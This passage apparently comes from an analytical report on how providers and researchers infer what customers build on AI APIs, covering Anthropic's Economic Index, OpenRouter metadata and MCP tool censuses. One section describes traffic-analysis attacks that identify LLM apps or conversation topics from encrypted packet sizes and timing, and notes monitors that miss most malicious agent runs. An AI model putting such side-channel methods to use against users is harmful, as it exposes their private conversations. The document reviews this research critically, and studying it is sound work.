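Anthropic's January 2026 report added nine of these, including how much freedom the user gives Claude and whether Claude succeeded. For Claude.ai, the researchers compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that Anthropic had permission to read because users had sent feedback on them. They had no such set for the API, so they tested the questions on internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither source fully represents real traffic and describe the measures as "directionally accurate" rather than exact. They found that Claude's answers to a simple question sometimes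 matched human ratings better than its answers to a detailed one, including for task success.

When outside researchers used Clio in 2026, Anthropic learned how easily a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the results. One measure does have outside support, as METR found that Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take correlated with developers' actual times from an earlier study.

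The clusters also vary by chance. Anthropic warns that running the system twice on the same data will produce different clusters, and that a single topic can be split among several. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to get an idea of what each category contains. By that standard, the Index's O*NET percentages are more trustworthy than its cluster sizes.

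Changing the model that classifies conversations can change the results even when the categories stay the same. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and found that 49% of Claude.ai conversations were automated. When they classified the same conversations with the older Sonnet 3.7, the figure was 45%. The January edition switched again, to Sonnet 4.5, so a change of two or three points between editions could reflect the new classifier rather than a change in customer behavior.

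### What four editions found

Every edition since September 2025 has covered API traffic, though in varying detail. The March edition continued the main series, and Anthropic moved some of its API results to an appendix. The main figures for the API are:

| Edition | Traffic from | Ten commonest tasks | Computer and mathematical tasks | Automated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 28% | 44% | 77% |
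| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | 32% | 46% | about 75% |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | 33% | up again | down sharply |

Anthropic's June 2026 report is the newest edition. Anthropic now samples continuously instead of for one week at a time and releases monthly API data. But the report's main text is mostly about chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. One of its few findings about the API is that personal use rises at weekends, as it does in chat, but from a lower base.

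Most computer and mathematical tasks are coding, which is the largest use in every edition. In the September clusters, marketing and other professional writing made up 4.7% of requests, and processing business and recruitment data made up 1.9%. By the January edition, office and administrative work had risen three percentage points to 13%, and Anthropic suggests that businesses were automating more of their routine back-office work.

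The 44% covers only customers in the sampling pool. They made up about half of first-party usage, so coding's share of all first-party traffic could be anywhere from 22%, if the other half did no coding, to 72%, if it did only coding. The true figure is surely nearer the middle of that range, but customers outside the pool may differ in important ways. For example, Tamkin and colleagues left out organisations with zero-retention agreements, which limit what Anthropic may store, and hospitals and banks have good reasons to want these agreements.

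The January edition also gives two sets of figures for the same shares of API traffic. One chapter puts computer and mathematical tasks at 46% and office work at 13%, while another puts them at 52% and 15%. Both shares are higher in the second chapter by a similar proportion, as they would be if its calculation left out about an eighth of the transcripts, perhaps those that matched no task. The six-point gap for computer and mathematical tasks is three times the rise from 44% to 46% since the previous edition.

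The ten most common tasks rose from 28% of API traffic to 32% in three months. Fixing software errors alone accounted for one transcript in ten. Anthropic suggests that the most valuable uses kept generating outsized value even as Claude became capable of more. That may be right, but one large customer could also have caused the rise. If 28 of every 100 requests are in the top ten and a single coding company adds six more of the same kind, the share becomes 34 out of 106, or 32%.

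Claude Code, Anthropic's own product of this kind, made up a large share of the sampled API traffic by February 2026, so the "business" data partly describes Anthropic's own application. Because Claude Code's small calls count as different tasks, the growth in coding was spread across many categories, and the share of the top ten tasks barely changed. A reader who saw only the list of tasks might think that many companies had started doing many kinds of programming.

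**Automation.** The Index sorts each transcript into one of five patterns. Two count as automation, where the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth or supplies feedback while Claude does the work. The other three count as augmentation, where the user learns something, refines a piece of work with Claude, or asks for comments on it. In September, 77% of API transcripts fit an automation pattern and 12% fit an augmentation pattern, while Claude.ai transcripts were split nearly evenly.

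Some of this difference probably comes from the way Anthropic collects the data. A person who improves a letter with Claude over five exchanges on Claude.ai produces one conversation that is clearly a collaboration. If the same person uses an application built on the API, the Index may sample only one of the five exchanges, and "make the second paragraph shorter" looks like a simple order. Automated requests can also come from people. A patient who asks a clinic's AI assistant to move an appointment is handing over a task, so the request would probably count as automated. The 77% is therefore compatible with the tool-call study's estimate that a person was involved in 73% of calls.

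Appel and colleagues also reported that automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of API tasks. This figure is especially unreliable for rare tasks, because they counted a pattern as zero if it was too small to publish. For example, a task might have 40 transcripts, with 16 direct orders and 8 in each of the three kinds of augmentation. Augmentation is more common, by 24 to 16. But if a pattern needs at least 15 transcripts to be published, all three kinds of augmentation count as zero and automation appears more common.

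The March edition reported a sharp fall in automation on the API but only a slight rise in augmentation. If both figures are right, a growing share of transcripts must fit none of the five patterns. Claude Code's small calls are a plausible cause, since a request to read one file partway through a long job is neither a complete task nor a collaboration.

In the January edition, Claude rated how much decision-making users left to it on a scale from 1 to 5. API customers left it less than Claude.ai users did at every level of complexity. This is consistent with API use being more automated, because a customer who asks Claude to translate a paragraph hands over the whole task but leaves it few decisions.

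Claude judged that it had succeeded in 49% of API transcripts and 67% of Claude.ai conversations. On the API, the estimated success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for those over five hours. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct. But because of the session-linking problem, Claude has to grade each API exchange in isolation. When the clinic's assistant requests a list of free slots, it has taken the right step but hasn't yet moved the appointment. Seeing only that step, Claude could reasonably call the task unfinished. The 49% therefore doesn't measure the share of business applications that work, or even the share of jobs that they complete.

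### One task, several applications

One cluster in the January edition, covering calendar scheduling, meeting coordination and appointment booking, would suit Larkfield's product very well. It made up 0.16% of API traffic, or about 1,600 of the million transcripts. These may come from products for clinics or hairdressers, or from an office assistant that arranges meetings for executives. The cluster's size doesn't show how many products of each kind there are, or whether any of them serve clinics.

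The difference matters more when mistakes are dangerous. Imagine that four customers send Claude the same ten-page medical record with the instruction "Summarise this record", and that Claude leaves out an allergy to penicillin:

| Customer | Use of the summary | Likely result of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A doctor reads it before prescribing | The patient may receive a dangerous drug |
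| Insurer | A claims handler decides whether to pay | Often none, but a valid claim could fail |
| Litigation firm | A lawyer looks for evidence of negligence | The firm may overlook its best argument |
| Student | Practice on an invented patient | A lower mark |

The Index would probably match all four to the same O*NET task, and that would be correct, because the task is the same. But a safety case for the hospital's product would need evidence that a doctor also checks the full record, while the student's would hardly need a safety case. The occupational label doesn't help either, because it refers to the occupation that typically performs the task, which may not be the occupation of anyone involved. In the June edition, Anthropic says that it can't conclusively identify the jobs of the people who make requests, and that knowing what an output is "doesn't tell you what it's for".

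A single application can also do several tasks. The hospital's software might summarise the record, choose billing codes, and draft a letter to the patient's family doctor. The Index would count these as three tasks, possibly in three occupational groups, and the published data would not show that they came from the same application.

Anthropic could close some of this gap by using Clio, which lets users write their own questions, to ask Claude what kind of organisation seems to have sent each request. The system prompt would often contain the answer. An insurer's prompt probably includes instructions to look for treatments that the policy covers, and a law firm's to list the dates when a doctor saw the patient.

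If a request contains only a record and a one-line instruction, however, asking who sent it could do more harm than good. Anthropic warns outside researchers that when a question demands a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even with little evidence. Claude might well answer "a hospital" each time, since such records usually come from hospitals. The results would then label thousands of deployments by insurers, lawyers and students as hospital deployments. Allowing Claude to answer "can't tell" would reduce this problem, and the share of those answers would show how often requests contain too little information to identify the customer.

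Claude can't determine from a transcript what happens after the response leaves the API, whatever question it is asked. Appel and colleagues write that when businesses automate a task, the output "flows directly to end users or downstream systems". That is a reasonable guess about most of the traffic, but the transcripts can't confirm it. Tamkin and colleagues list the inability to see how outputs are used among Clio's fundamental limitations, and recommend combining Clio with surveys and other studies of real-world effects.

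Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. API requests contain almost no evidence of these changes. Interviewers can also ask who reads the summaries an insurer generates and what happens when one is wrong. But 58 companies that agreed to talk are a much smaller and more selective sample than a million transcripts.

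## OpenRouter: metadata, subject tags and apps that name themselves

Anthropic had to interview companies to learn what their applications did. OpenRouter, which resells access to other companies' models, has an easier source of information because apps can send their names with their requests. An OpenRouter customer can use more than 300 models from over 60 providers with one account, and OpenRouter forwards each request to the model the customer chose.

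OpenRouter knows about its customers' applications at three levels of detail. It records metadata for every request, runs a small sample of prompts through software that assigns a subject, and stores the name of any app that sends one. If Larkfield bought its model access through OpenRouter, the clinic's assistant might look like this:

| Level | Coverage | What OpenRouter might learn |
|---|---|---|
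| Metadata | Every request | An Irish customer sends a few hundred tokens to a cheap model, which calls a tool |
| Subject tag | About 0.25% of prompts | Health, or perhaps business software |
| App's own name | Apps that choose to send it | Larkfield's web address and the product's name |

### Metadata without the text

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses the first two levels to study more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models process text). The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had no access to prompts or answers. For each of billions of requests, they had the time, the model, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, the delay, whether the customer streamed or cancelled the answer, and whether the model called a tool.

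Token counts give a rough idea of what a request involves. The average prompt grew about fourfold, from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, while the average answer grew from about 150 to 400. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the typical request is now less about open-ended writing and more about reasoning over material that the user supplies, such as code or long documents. That may be right, but a chat app that resends the whole conversation with each new message also produces long prompts and short answers, for example when a user is fifty messages into a fantasy story.

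The published averages are also slightly inconsistent. The average prompt of 6,000 tokens and the average answer of 400 add up to 6,400, but the reported average total is a little over 5,400. Perhaps the two calculations cover different weeks.

A tool call is better evidence that an application does more than produce text. The researchers measured the share of tokens in requests that ended with a tool call and describe these as successful invocations. But as with the clinic's calendar, the integrator's software may not have carried out the action. The measure also misses applications that offered the model a tool it didn't need. OpenRouter began recording offers of tools only in September 2025, so the researchers left out how often applications made them.

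The OpenRouter study cites longer prompts, more tool calls and the popularity of reasoning models as evidence that the median request is now "part of a structured, agent-like loop". But it reports averages and shares of tokens, which a few very large requests can dominate, rather than medians. If 90 requests have 1,000 tokens each and 10 have 50,000, the average is 5,900, close to the published figure. The ten large requests make up 85% of all tokens, but the median request has only 1,000.

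Timing offers some evidence about whether an application is in real use. The researchers argue that new open models saw production use because their traffic stayed high after the first weeks. But a steady supply of newcomers, each trying the model for a few days, would also keep traffic high. The researchers also followed the same users over time, which is more informative. Most groups of users shrank quickly, but in two of the best cases, including the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40% were still active in the fifth month. A customer who uses the same model for five months is probably running something that people rely on. Customers who stop may have ended an experiment or just switched to a newer model.

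Aubakirova and colleagues estimated where usage came from using each account's billing location, because they considered location data from the requests too imprecise. By this measure, Asia's share of usage rose from about 13% to 31%. They acknowledge that some customers pay through third parties, and that a large company may pay for offices in several regions from one account.

For business applications, a more basic problem is that the billing country shows where the company is, while its end users could be anywhere. Larkfield pays its bills in Ireland, so if it sold the assistant to clinics in Portugal, their patients' usage would count as Irish. The billing country is a reasonable proxy for the location of a hobbyist who pays with her own card.

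Prompt language doesn't reliably indicate where an application's users are either. English accounted for 83% of tokens, although more than half of usage came from outside the United States. Many people outside the US work in English, and an integrator may write an English system prompt for a product whose users all speak Thai.

It is also unclear whether the 31% is a share of spending or of token demand, because the researchers describe it as the first in one chapter and the second in another. The two shares can differ greatly, because customers paid about 4 cents per million tokens for one of the cheapest models and about $35 for GPT-5 Pro.

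### The first 1,000 characters

OpenRouter takes a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and passes up to the first 1,000 characters of each to a general text classifier from Google. The classifier returns one or more subjects, such as programming or roleplaying games, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers ignored subjects that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest into broader categories.

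The sample is easily large enough, since 0.25% of a billion requests is 2.5 million. The likely biases are a bigger problem, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce them.

One bias arises because the classifier reads only the beginning of each prompt. At roughly four characters per token, a 6,000-token prompt has 24,000 characters, of which the classifier reads about 4%. Programming prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, and it reads about 1% of those. If those characters come from the system prompt, the tag describes the integrator's instructions rather than the end user's request. That could help identify a product, because Larkfield's system prompt opens with the assistant's job and the clinic's name. But a coding agent would get the tag "programming" even when its user wants help with a wedding guest list, and a prompt that opens with half a page of formatting rules might get no tag at all.

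The confidence threshold overstates the share of subjects that are easy to recognise. If 40% of requests are programming, and the classifier confidently labels 90% of those but only 50% of everything else, then out of every 100 requests it labels 36 as programming and 30 as something else. Programming then appears to have a 55% share. The researchers have a category for prompts that fit nowhere, but they omit it from most of their analyses, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

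Google's subject categories also fit applications poorly. About 80% of the tokens in the science category fell under machine learning and AI, which *State of AI* interprets as people mostly asking AI about AI. System prompts that begin by telling the model it is an AI could also be a cause. The category definitions also differ between versions of the study. The PDF includes adult content in roleplay, where it makes up 15% of the tokens. The web version lists adult content separately, which would noticeably reduce the amount of roleplay in the same traffic.

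It is unclear whose prompts are in the sample. According to the PDF of the study, OpenRouter tags only prompts from customers who have agreed to share data for a discount. OpenRouter's documentation lists the discount as 1%, and the setting is off by default. A hospital that spends $10,000 a month would be unlikely to share its prompts to save $100, so a sample of volunteers would contain few applications that handle confidential data. But OpenRouter also says in its documentation that it categorises prompts from customers who haven't opted in and stores those results anonymously. The web version of the study leaves out the paragraph about opting in. OpenRouter may have changed its practice, or the researchers may have misdescribed it. If the sample includes all customers, it doesn't have this bias.

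Programming's share also depends on the unit of measurement. It passed 50% of tokens in late 2025, but programming prompts were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones, so half of the tokens would correspond to only 20–25% of requests. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the reported starting share of about 11% dates from early 2025 and consistent tagging began only in May.

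Even a perfectly accurate tag wouldn't identify an application, because OpenRouter doesn't link the tags to individual customers. Nobody can use them to tell whether a thousand health prompts came from one product or two hundred.

### Whether OpenRouter's customers are typical

Aubakirova and colleagues say in their limitations section that their data offer only a partial view and don't cover enterprise usage, locally hosted models or closed internal systems. That description is more accurate than their claim that the data are "a representative cross-section of how developers and end-users actually invoke language models".

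OpenRouter's main attraction is that customers can switch easily between models, which matters most to people who are experimenting or watching prices. A bank that has settled on one model needs a reseller less. People who run open models on their own computers don't appear in the data. The researchers point out that this omission mostly affects small models, whose use may have grown overall even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

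Promotions can change the mix as well. For most of the period, programming often made up over 80% of the tokens sent to xAI's models. The mix suddenly broadened in late November 2025, around the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free.

Comparing OpenRouter's figures for Claude with Anthropic's own partly tests the claim. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens. In Anthropic's Economic Index, computer and mathematical work made up 46% of API transcripts in November 2025. The first figure counts tokens and the second counts transcripts. If coding requests are three to four times as long as others, 46% of transcripts corresponds to 72–77% of tokens. The remaining difference could easily come from how the two sources define their categories. So OpenRouter's Claude customers may be fairly similar to Anthropic's direct customers,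 at least in how much they program.

There is no such check for the study's most surprising result, that roleplay made up about half of the tokens for open models, which anyone can download. The researchers suggest that roleplayers may prefer these models because they have fewer content filters. But companies that use the same models for office work may run them on their own servers, where OpenRouter can't count the tokens. The sample of 100 trillion tokens makes the figure precise for OpenRouter, but no more accurate for use elsewhere.

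### Apps that send their own names

At the third level, OpenRouter doesn't have to infer the product, because integrators can identify their app by adding a header called `HTTP-Referer` to each request. A header is information sent with a request but separate from the prompt, and this one contains the app's web address. The address becomes the app's unique identifier, and a second header sets its display name. In return, the integrator gets detailed statistics on its own usage and a place in public rankings of the apps that use the most tokens. Each model's page also lists the apps that use that model most.

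A web address identifies a specific product, which subjects and token counts can't do. From a thousand prompts about appointments, an analyst could conclude that the sender is probably a scheduling assistant, but there may be hundreds of those. With the address, anybody can open the website, read what the product is for, find out who sells it and write to the company with questions about human review. The address also helps group the product's traffic, because Larkfield can send it from every account and key that the product uses.

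But the header is self-reported, and OpenRouter's documentation describes no check that the sender owns the address. OpenRouter's instructions for keeping an app out of the rankings say that someone calling another person's app can't hide it, which implies that one customer can send another's address.

This needn't involve dishonesty. The makers of a free coding tool might build their address into the software, so that thousands of people who run it from their own accounts send the same one. The address identifies the tool but not the people or companies that use it. A developer who copies the tool's code to build something different might forget to change the address, and OpenRouter would then count the new product's traffic towards the original tool. Even when Larkfield sends its address correctly, OpenRouter learns the name of the integrator's product but not the clinics' names.

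Integrators also choose their apps' categories from a fixed list of 15. Five are for coding tools, four for creative apps, four for writing and productivity, and two for entertainment. Legal tools have a category, but health care, finance and education don't. Larkfield could call its product a "personal agent" or leave the category out. If it sent "healthcare", OpenRouter would drop the word without an error message.

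The apps that send their names are unlikely to be typical. The main reward for doing so is publicity, which matters a lot to a new coding tool but not to an insurer's internal claims system. A company that is breaking a provider's rules has a good reason not to send its name. Integrators that want only the statistics can send a separate header that keeps a new app off the public pages, so OpenRouter probably knows of more internal applications than the rankings show. Outsiders can't conclude anything from an app's absence, because it may be hidden or unnamed, or its maker may not use OpenRouter.

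### Identifying applications from encrypted traffic

The OpenRouter study used metadata to describe traffic in bulk. Security researchers have tried to identify individual applications or subjects from the size and timing of messages alone. They assume an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, who can record encrypted traffic but can't read it.

Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length, since the encrypted version is only longer by a small constant. Most AI services also stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The eavesdropper therefore gets a long series of sizes and delays, which depend on the words in the answer, the speed of the model and any pauses while the application uses a tool.

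In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested their system, AgentPrint, on GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people create and share. They recorded 7,311 conversations with 50 popular GPTs. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes travelling in each direction in each slice. A neural network then uses these 7,200 numbers to pick one of the 50 GPTs. It achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of each GPT's conversations that the system finds.

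AgentPrint was best at recognising GPTs with unusual tools. A picture, for example, arrives in a large burst after a long wait. AgentPrint more often confused GPTs that mostly produced ordinary text with one another, even though Zhang and colleagues had excluded GPTs with no special capabilities and text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters. An appointment assistant that writes two-line replies would probably be harder to recognise than anything in their test.

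AgentPrint's score fell only slightly, to 0.848, when the traffic also included 166 GPTs outside the chosen 50. AgentPrint can't name an application for which it has no examples, so its best possible answer for these GPTs is "none of the 50". Only about 6% of the conversations in the dataset came from them, so the small drop is weak evidence of how AgentPrint would perform on real traffic. More than 755,000 GPTs existed by October 2024, so real traffic would probably contain a larger share of unfamiliar ones, and each is another chance for a false match.

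In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to detect a single subject, the legality of money laundering. They prepared 100 wordings of the question and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. After mixing this traffic with up to 11,716 unrelated questions per model, they trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing and tested them on 20 wordings excluded from training. The results therefore apply to new wordings of the same question, but not to new subjects.

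They then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the target conversations without a single false alarm. The data behind this projection are thin. When precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls below 100% in their results, it often drops straight to 10.5% at the point where the classifier finds half of the targets. One false alarm in about 2,340 test questions would produce exactly that figure. It implies 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 questions, and

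0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%.

"100% precision" seems to mean no false alarms in roughly 2,340 attempts, which is too few to show that the classifier would work at a ratio of 10,000 to one. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise interpreting the result conservatively. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random-length text to streamed answers, which makes the attack harder but doesn't completely prevent it.

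Newer experiments cover more kinds of work. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted prompts into six categories, including summarisation and code generation. Their classifiers used only the size and timing of the answers, and identified the category of new prompts 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, and identified the task about 85% of the time.

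The second result depended heavily on how the agents were organised. In some teams a central planner assigned the work, and in others the agents communicated directly. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An integrator that reorganised its software could therefore become much harder to recognise, even if the product did the same job.

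Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, compared 13 methods on 3,114 runs by agents doing 20 tasks. The best method matched 73% of runs to the right one of five broad scenarios, such as answering general questions or operating an app. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate at telling misuse from legitimate work, but always answering "harmless" would have been right 90% of the time, because 189 of the 209 runs in the test were harmless. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four of them caught nearly every attack on a website but no cases of writing malicious code, because traffic from writing malicious code looks like traffic from ordinary programming. Every task in the test had also appeared in the training data, so a new kind of misuse might be even harder to catch.

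### The provider's position

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers, says this approach requires a place on the network to record the traffic and a trained model for each agent and provider. It also says the answer is only probable and doesn't identify a particular user.

A model provider's job is much easier than an eavesdropper's in most respects. The provider can often read the text, knows which account sent the request, and has exact token counts, which an eavesdropper must estimate through padding. It also doesn't need the traffic between an agent and the rest of the internet. When Li, Gao and colleagues gave eight of the methods only the agents' calls to the model, accuracy at recognising scenarios rose by 5.6 percentage points on average.

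But the eavesdropper in these experiments also has some advantages over the provider. It sits close to one user, and the researchers generally assume that it can tell where each interaction begins and ends. The provider receives Larkfield's requests from a server that may be handling forty clinics at once, so it faces the session-linking problem again. An eavesdropper can also record the other websites that a user's browser contacts. Including this traffic raised AgentPrint's score on the 50 GPTs from 0.824 to 0.866.

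The more important difference is that the eavesdropper starts with a list, such as 50 GPTs, six kinds of prompt or one forbidden subject, and looks for a match, while the provider wants to know what an unfamiliar customer has built. That product may not be on any list, and none of these experiments shows that metadata alone can identify it.

Metadata could still be useful when a provider has agreed not to store the text. OpenRouter, for example, could train a classifier on the traffic of apps that send their names, then look for unnamed accounts with similar patterns. It would probably find more coding tools and chat apps. The classifier would label the clinic's assistant as the most similar kind of app it knows, or as unknown, because too few products like it have a reason to send their names.

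## Reading applications from published tool descriptions

A tool schema can reveal much more about an unfamiliar product than the size and timing of its messages can. Many developers publish their schemas, so researchers can study them without access to anyone's traffic. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, in collaboration with the Bank of England.

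The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to other software. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, an input schema and usually a description. The application fetches the list of tools from the server, passes it to the model with the user's request, and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. The model provider therefore often receives the same text that the developer published.

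### Sorting 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star. He added servers from Smithery, a public directory, and from two popular lists, which produced 73,338 candidates. He then used Claude to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers that clearly listed their tools. This left 19,388 servers.

Claude then sorted each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools plan or calculate, and action tools change something outside the model. In the clinic's assistant, `find_slots` would be a perception tool and `move_appointment` an action tool. Claude also matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the occupational catalogue that Anthropic's Economic Index uses.

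To estimate the stakes, Stein linked the tasks to occupations and used a survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, but finance had more high-stakes tools than the overall pattern predicted. The score can be too high because a tool gets the score of a whole occupation even if it does a minor part of the job. Stein found that medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The score can also be too low. `move_appointment` would probably count as a receptionist's work, and receptionists' survey ratings reflect little of the risk to patients.

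Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of the labels without seeing Claude's answers. When classifying tools as perception, reasoning or action, they agreed with Claude on 81% of them. For the broad type of work, they agreed on 74% of tools and 78% of servers. The server figure is less impressive than it looks because Claude had labelled 68% of servers as software and IT, so a person who chose that label every time would have agreed with it on about 68% of them. Agreement among the people was only 0.32 for servers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stein considered the narrower task labels even less reliable and based his results on the broad ones.

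### Nine tenths of downloads

| Type of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% |
| General-purpose | 14% | 45% |

The first three rows add up to 100%, while the last two are separate classifications of the same tools. General-purpose tools, such as web browsers and command lines, work in open environments rather than in one service.

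General-purpose tools account for much of the 90% of downloads labelled as software and IT, so that figure may overstate how much of agents' work is software. These tools make up 45% of all downloads, and only 10% of downloads fall outside software and IT, so at least 35% of all downloads must be general-purpose tools that Claude labelled as IT. An agent can use a browser to test a website, book a flight or apply for a mortgage. In Anthropic's sample of actual tool calls, software engineering made up only about half.

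Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Stein counted installations from two public registries of software packages, NPM and PyPI, and could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. A company that starts a new virtual machine for every test might install the same server hundreds of times a day. If Larkfield ran an MCP server on its own computers, forty clinics could use it all year without a single download. Stein warns that the download figures may mostly show which tools developers try out. Smithery counts uses, including those of remotely hosted servers, and the IT share was lower in its data. Stein reports that share as 80% in his main text, but as 65% and 75% under two different weightings in his appendix.

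On NPM, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so one wrong label on a popular server could noticeably change the totals. Because Stein had no usage data for individual tools, he counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose people install two servers 1,000 times each, one with a single search tool and the other with 20 browser tools, 15 of which take actions. The method would count 15,000 action uses out of 21,000, or 71%, even if everyone used the browser only to read.

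This matters for the study's best-known trend, the rise in action tools' share of downloads. In Stein's abstract the share rises from 27% to 65% over 16 months, but in the institute's blog post, AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, it starts at 24%. Neither text explains the difference. Other figures also differ slightly, such as the share of servers built with AI help (28% in the paper and 29% in the post), so the two probably used different versions of the data. The starting value would be sensitive to such changes because there were only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025. The three-point gap amounts to about 2,400 downloads, which one modestly popular server could account for. The rise is far too large to be explained this way. But Stein attributes it mainly to general-purpose browser and computer-use tools, so it is better evidence that agents can act than of which tasks they perform.

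The number of payment servers seems to have grown about as fast as the number of public tools overall. According to AISI's post, servers that can execute payments increased from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. The paper's figures are 47 at the start and 1,578 by February 2026, a 34-fold increase, while the total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period. It is unclear whether all 1,578 servers can move money, because the caption of Stein's chart describes them as servers with "any tools for payments", which could include some that only display invoices.

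Even so, the count could be a useful early warning. A payment server for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, months before Coinbase announced on its website a wallet for agents. If a financial regulator had noticed the server, it could have started asking questions before there was much traffic to study.

### The same tools under stricter questions

In September 2026 the AI company Cohere published a larger collection, with 696,291 tools from seven public directories. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) examines which work tasks developers have built tools to automate completely. Stein instructed Claude to pick the single best O*NET task for each tool, so even a tool that did a tiny part of a task received a match. Cohere also found the closest task, but then had a language model check whether the tool performed it. Tools failed this check if they only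 informed a person or handled one step of a process that a person coordinates.

Only 2.6% of the tools, about 18,000, passed. Of the 923 occupations in the analysis, 419 had no tools. Most of the tools that matched an occupation were in computing, which agrees with Stein's result.

Cohere calls 2.6% a lower bound because a public collection can miss tools but can't overcount them. That argument is reasonable for the number of tools but not for the percentage, since including private tools would lower the percentage if most of them do single steps. The language model may also have accepted too many tools for vague tasks. It accepted more than a thousand for one graphic design task, "Use computer software to generate new images".

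The percentage doesn't measure how much work AI applications can do, either, because it counts tools individually and an application can combine several. Cohere grouped the tools that failed into 1,136 categories of work, and 693 of these were recognisable work divided into smaller pieces than O*NET uses. The clinic's `find_slots` would fail the test because it only provides information, but the assistant combines it with `move_appointment` to do the whole job.

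In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools from source code, an even larger census than Stein's. Of the tools they could classify, only 15% were for software development, compared with 67% in Stein's study, and they concluded that MCP has "outgrown" the field. Much of this gap probably comes from how each study defined software development. Stein's category covers the design and maintenance of IT systems in general, while Tang and colleagues' 18 categories include separate ones for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence. They also had to set aside a fifth of their tools because the description was missing or unreadable or the input details were missing.

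### `send_payment` and `run_code`

Suppose a provider sees a tool called `send_payment` in a customer's requests. The name is strong evidence that a mistake could cost somebody money, and the parameters may show how easily the mistake could be undone. Stein had Claude record the payment details each server requires. A tool that takes a `wallet_address` and a `gas_price` (a network fee) pays in cryptocurrency, and the transfer may be irreversible. One that takes an `invoice_id` and a `card_token` charges a card for a particular bill, and the customer can usually dispute the charge.

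The schema is weaker evidence of what the product is, since a payroll system, a shop's refund desk and a trading bot could all use `send_payment`. It also doesn't show whether a person has to approve each payment. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers and found that only 37.2% require approval before a tool runs. Applications that handle money may require approval more often, but a provider shouldn't assume that most do.

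A `run_code` tool may have just one parameter, the text of the program to run. That program could analyse crop yields, delete a database or send a payment. A worked example in Stein's instructions to Claude rates Desktop Commander, a server that can run any command on the user's computer, as having no payment function. That correctly describes its purpose, but an agent could still use it to pay for something. The count of payment servers therefore leaves out agents that pay through a browser or a script.

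A tool identifies a product well when few other kinds of product have a use for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the products on an API are for coding, that all of these offer `run_code`, and that 40% of other products also offer it, for calculations and spreadsheets. Seeing `run_code` raises the probability that a product is for coding from 10% to only 22%. Now suppose that 1% of products are for insurers, that half of these offer `submit_insurance_claim`, and that one in a thousand other products does. Seeing that tool raises the probability that a product is for insurers from 1% to 83%.

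For general-purpose tools, the provider can learn more from the calls than from the schema, because the model writes the program and the provider has a copy of it. A script that adds up overdue invoices makes the task fairly clear. Stein had no access to calls, and he acknowledges that his method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with such tools. He suggests instead studying published "skills", which are instructions for specific workflows that combine several tools. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) does this by matching skills on GitHub to O*NET tasks.

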